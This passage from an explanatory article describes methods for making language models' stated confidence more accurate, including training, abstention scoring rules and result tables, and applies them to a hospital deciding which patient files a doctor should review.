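Unlike recalibration, training improved the ranking, but the gains were smaller on StrategyQA, the dataset with yes-or-no questions. On that dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.625 to 0.675 for Llama and from 0.513 to 0.515 for Ministral.

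A trained model can also estimate whether a closed model's answers are right. Li and colleagues trained Llama to do this for GPT-4o. Llama's estimates had an average calibration error of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and receives rewards, faces an extra obstacle because models may rarely state low confidence. A typical reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. A wrong answer would receive −0.90 at 95% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%. The model can learn this difference only if it sometimes writes 10%. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang and colleagues found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before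 this training.

When a model is trained to state its confidence as a number, the training signal for each number is provably proportional to how often the model writes it. If a model writes 95 in 99% of its responses, the signals for all the numbers add up to at most 0.02, however large the penalty for being wrong. This helps explain why such training reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error without making its confidence better at identifying errors.

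CalibSFT teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale first. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 60% of the responses to a question are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. Training then gives each target value equal weight. The model learns to state its confidence from all the responses, but it learns to reason only from the right ones so that it doesn't imitate its mistakes.

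Adding this first stage improved the average calibration error and AUROC of all five reinforcement learning methods tested. For the method with the reward described above, calibration error on mathematical questions fell from 0.145 to 0.086 and AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. On general questions, which weren't part of the training, calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.18, but AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. The first stage alone lowered AUROC on those questions from 0.66 to 0.61, so it doesn't replace reinforcement learning.

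These methods train a model's confidence in its answer. To train it to estimate the probability of an outcome, a hospital would use the patient's diagnosis as the training target instead of whether the model's answer was right.

### Allowing "I don't know"

A model that may abstain can avoid some errors, but only if it abstains on cases it would get wrong. Wu and colleagues' *BAS*, short for Behavioral Alignment Score, measures whether stated confidence is good enough to decide when to abstain. For a threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points, and abstaining scores 0. On average, answering then scores at least as well as abstaining if the chance of being right is at least *t*.

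The score assumes that the model answers whenever its stated confidence *s* is at least *t*, and it averages the points over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right answer therefore earns *s*, and a wrong one earns

−∫ *t* / (1 − *t*) d*t* = *s* + ln(1 − *s*),

with the integral running from 0 to *s*.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −0.81 |
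| 95% | 0.95 | −2.05 |
| 99.99% | 1.00 | −8.21 |

If *s* is the stated confidence and *p* is the true chance of being right, the expected score is *s* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*), which is highest when *s* = *p*, so a model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. A wrong answer at 100% would incur an infinite penalty, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%. The choice of cap greatly affects the scores of models that often write 100. The score also includes very high thresholds, so a hospital with one known threshold would learn more from the harm at that threshold.

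All 12 models scored below zero on short factual questions, so never answering would have been better by this measure. On medical exam questions, they scored between 0.39 and 0.76. Asking for three candidate answers with probabilities in one reply, instead of a single answer, raised the scores of all five models tested on the factual questions. Llama 3.3 70B improved from −2.97 to −0.25, with almost no change in accuracy or ranking.

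Isotonic regression raised Llama's score further, to 0.024, but assigning every answer a confidence of 19.4%, the model's accuracy, would have scored about 0.020. Recalibration stopped the heavy losses from overconfidence, but Llama's confidence was still little help in choosing which questions to answer.

Zong and colleagues instead let the model decide when to abstain. Their I-CALM prompt asks for a confidence score, states the payoffs and lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" scores 0.4. If *p* is the model's chance of being right, answering scores *p* − (1 − *p*) on average. This is more than 0.4 when *p* is above 70%, so the model should answer in those cases.

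The researchers then asked the model for its best guess on each question it had declined, to check whether it had abstained on the right ones. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 97% | 53.3% | 99.4% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 46.8% |
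| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 80.8% |
| Outside cut-off on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 82.2% |

When simply given permission to abstain, GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. I-CALM was more selective, but an outside cut-off set to answer the same share of questions did slightly better. For the other two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, I-CALM did better than the outside cut-off, so neither approach is clearly better. GPT-5 mini also didn't fully follow the payoffs, since answering only when it had more than a 70% chance of being right would have kept its error rate below 30%.

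The hospital can use the outcome probability, *p*, to calculate when a doctor should take over the recommendation. Suppose a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, a missed case as 9 and a doctor's review, which always finds the right answer, as 0.5. Referral causes 1 − *p* units of harm on average, which is less than a review when *p* is above 50%. Not referring causes 9*p*, which is less than a review when *p* is below 5.6%. The doctor should review every patient in between. With the isotonic probabilities from the 1,000 files, she would review 205 patients, and the total harm would fall from 245 to about 178.

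### Choosing a method

If the hospital has no past results, it should ask the agent for the probability of the outcome and, in a fresh context, for the probability that the patient is healthy, then normalise the two if they add up to more than 1. A scale from 0 to 20 may serve as well as one from 0 to 100. If the budget allows, the hospital should also run the agent several times per file. Until diagnoses arrive, it can use the probabilities to decide which files a doctor should see first, but it has no evidence that patients given a 10% probability have the outcome 10% of the time. It should record every probability from the start so that it can recalibrate later.

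If the hospital has a few hundred past results, recalibration offers the largest improvement for the least effort. When few of the patients were ill, Platt scaling, which fits only two parameters, is safer than isotonic regression, which may fit chance variation. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, recalibration won't help find the risky cases, and the hospital needs a better signal, such as agreement across repeated samples. The hospital can also add a deferral rule with a guaranteed limit on the error rate, but 200 cases will rarely support a limit as strict as 10%.

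With access to token probabilities, the hospital can break ties between stated scores by averaging the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, and it can use the stronger version of DINCO. It can recalibrate the probability of "yes" like any other score, but it shouldn't treat the raw probability as the chance of illness, especially after the model has reasoned. With past results, it can combine several scores in one logistic regression and test on separate cases whether the combination ranks patients better than the best single score. Training is worth considering only if the hospital also has the model's weights and a few thousand cases with known diagnoses.
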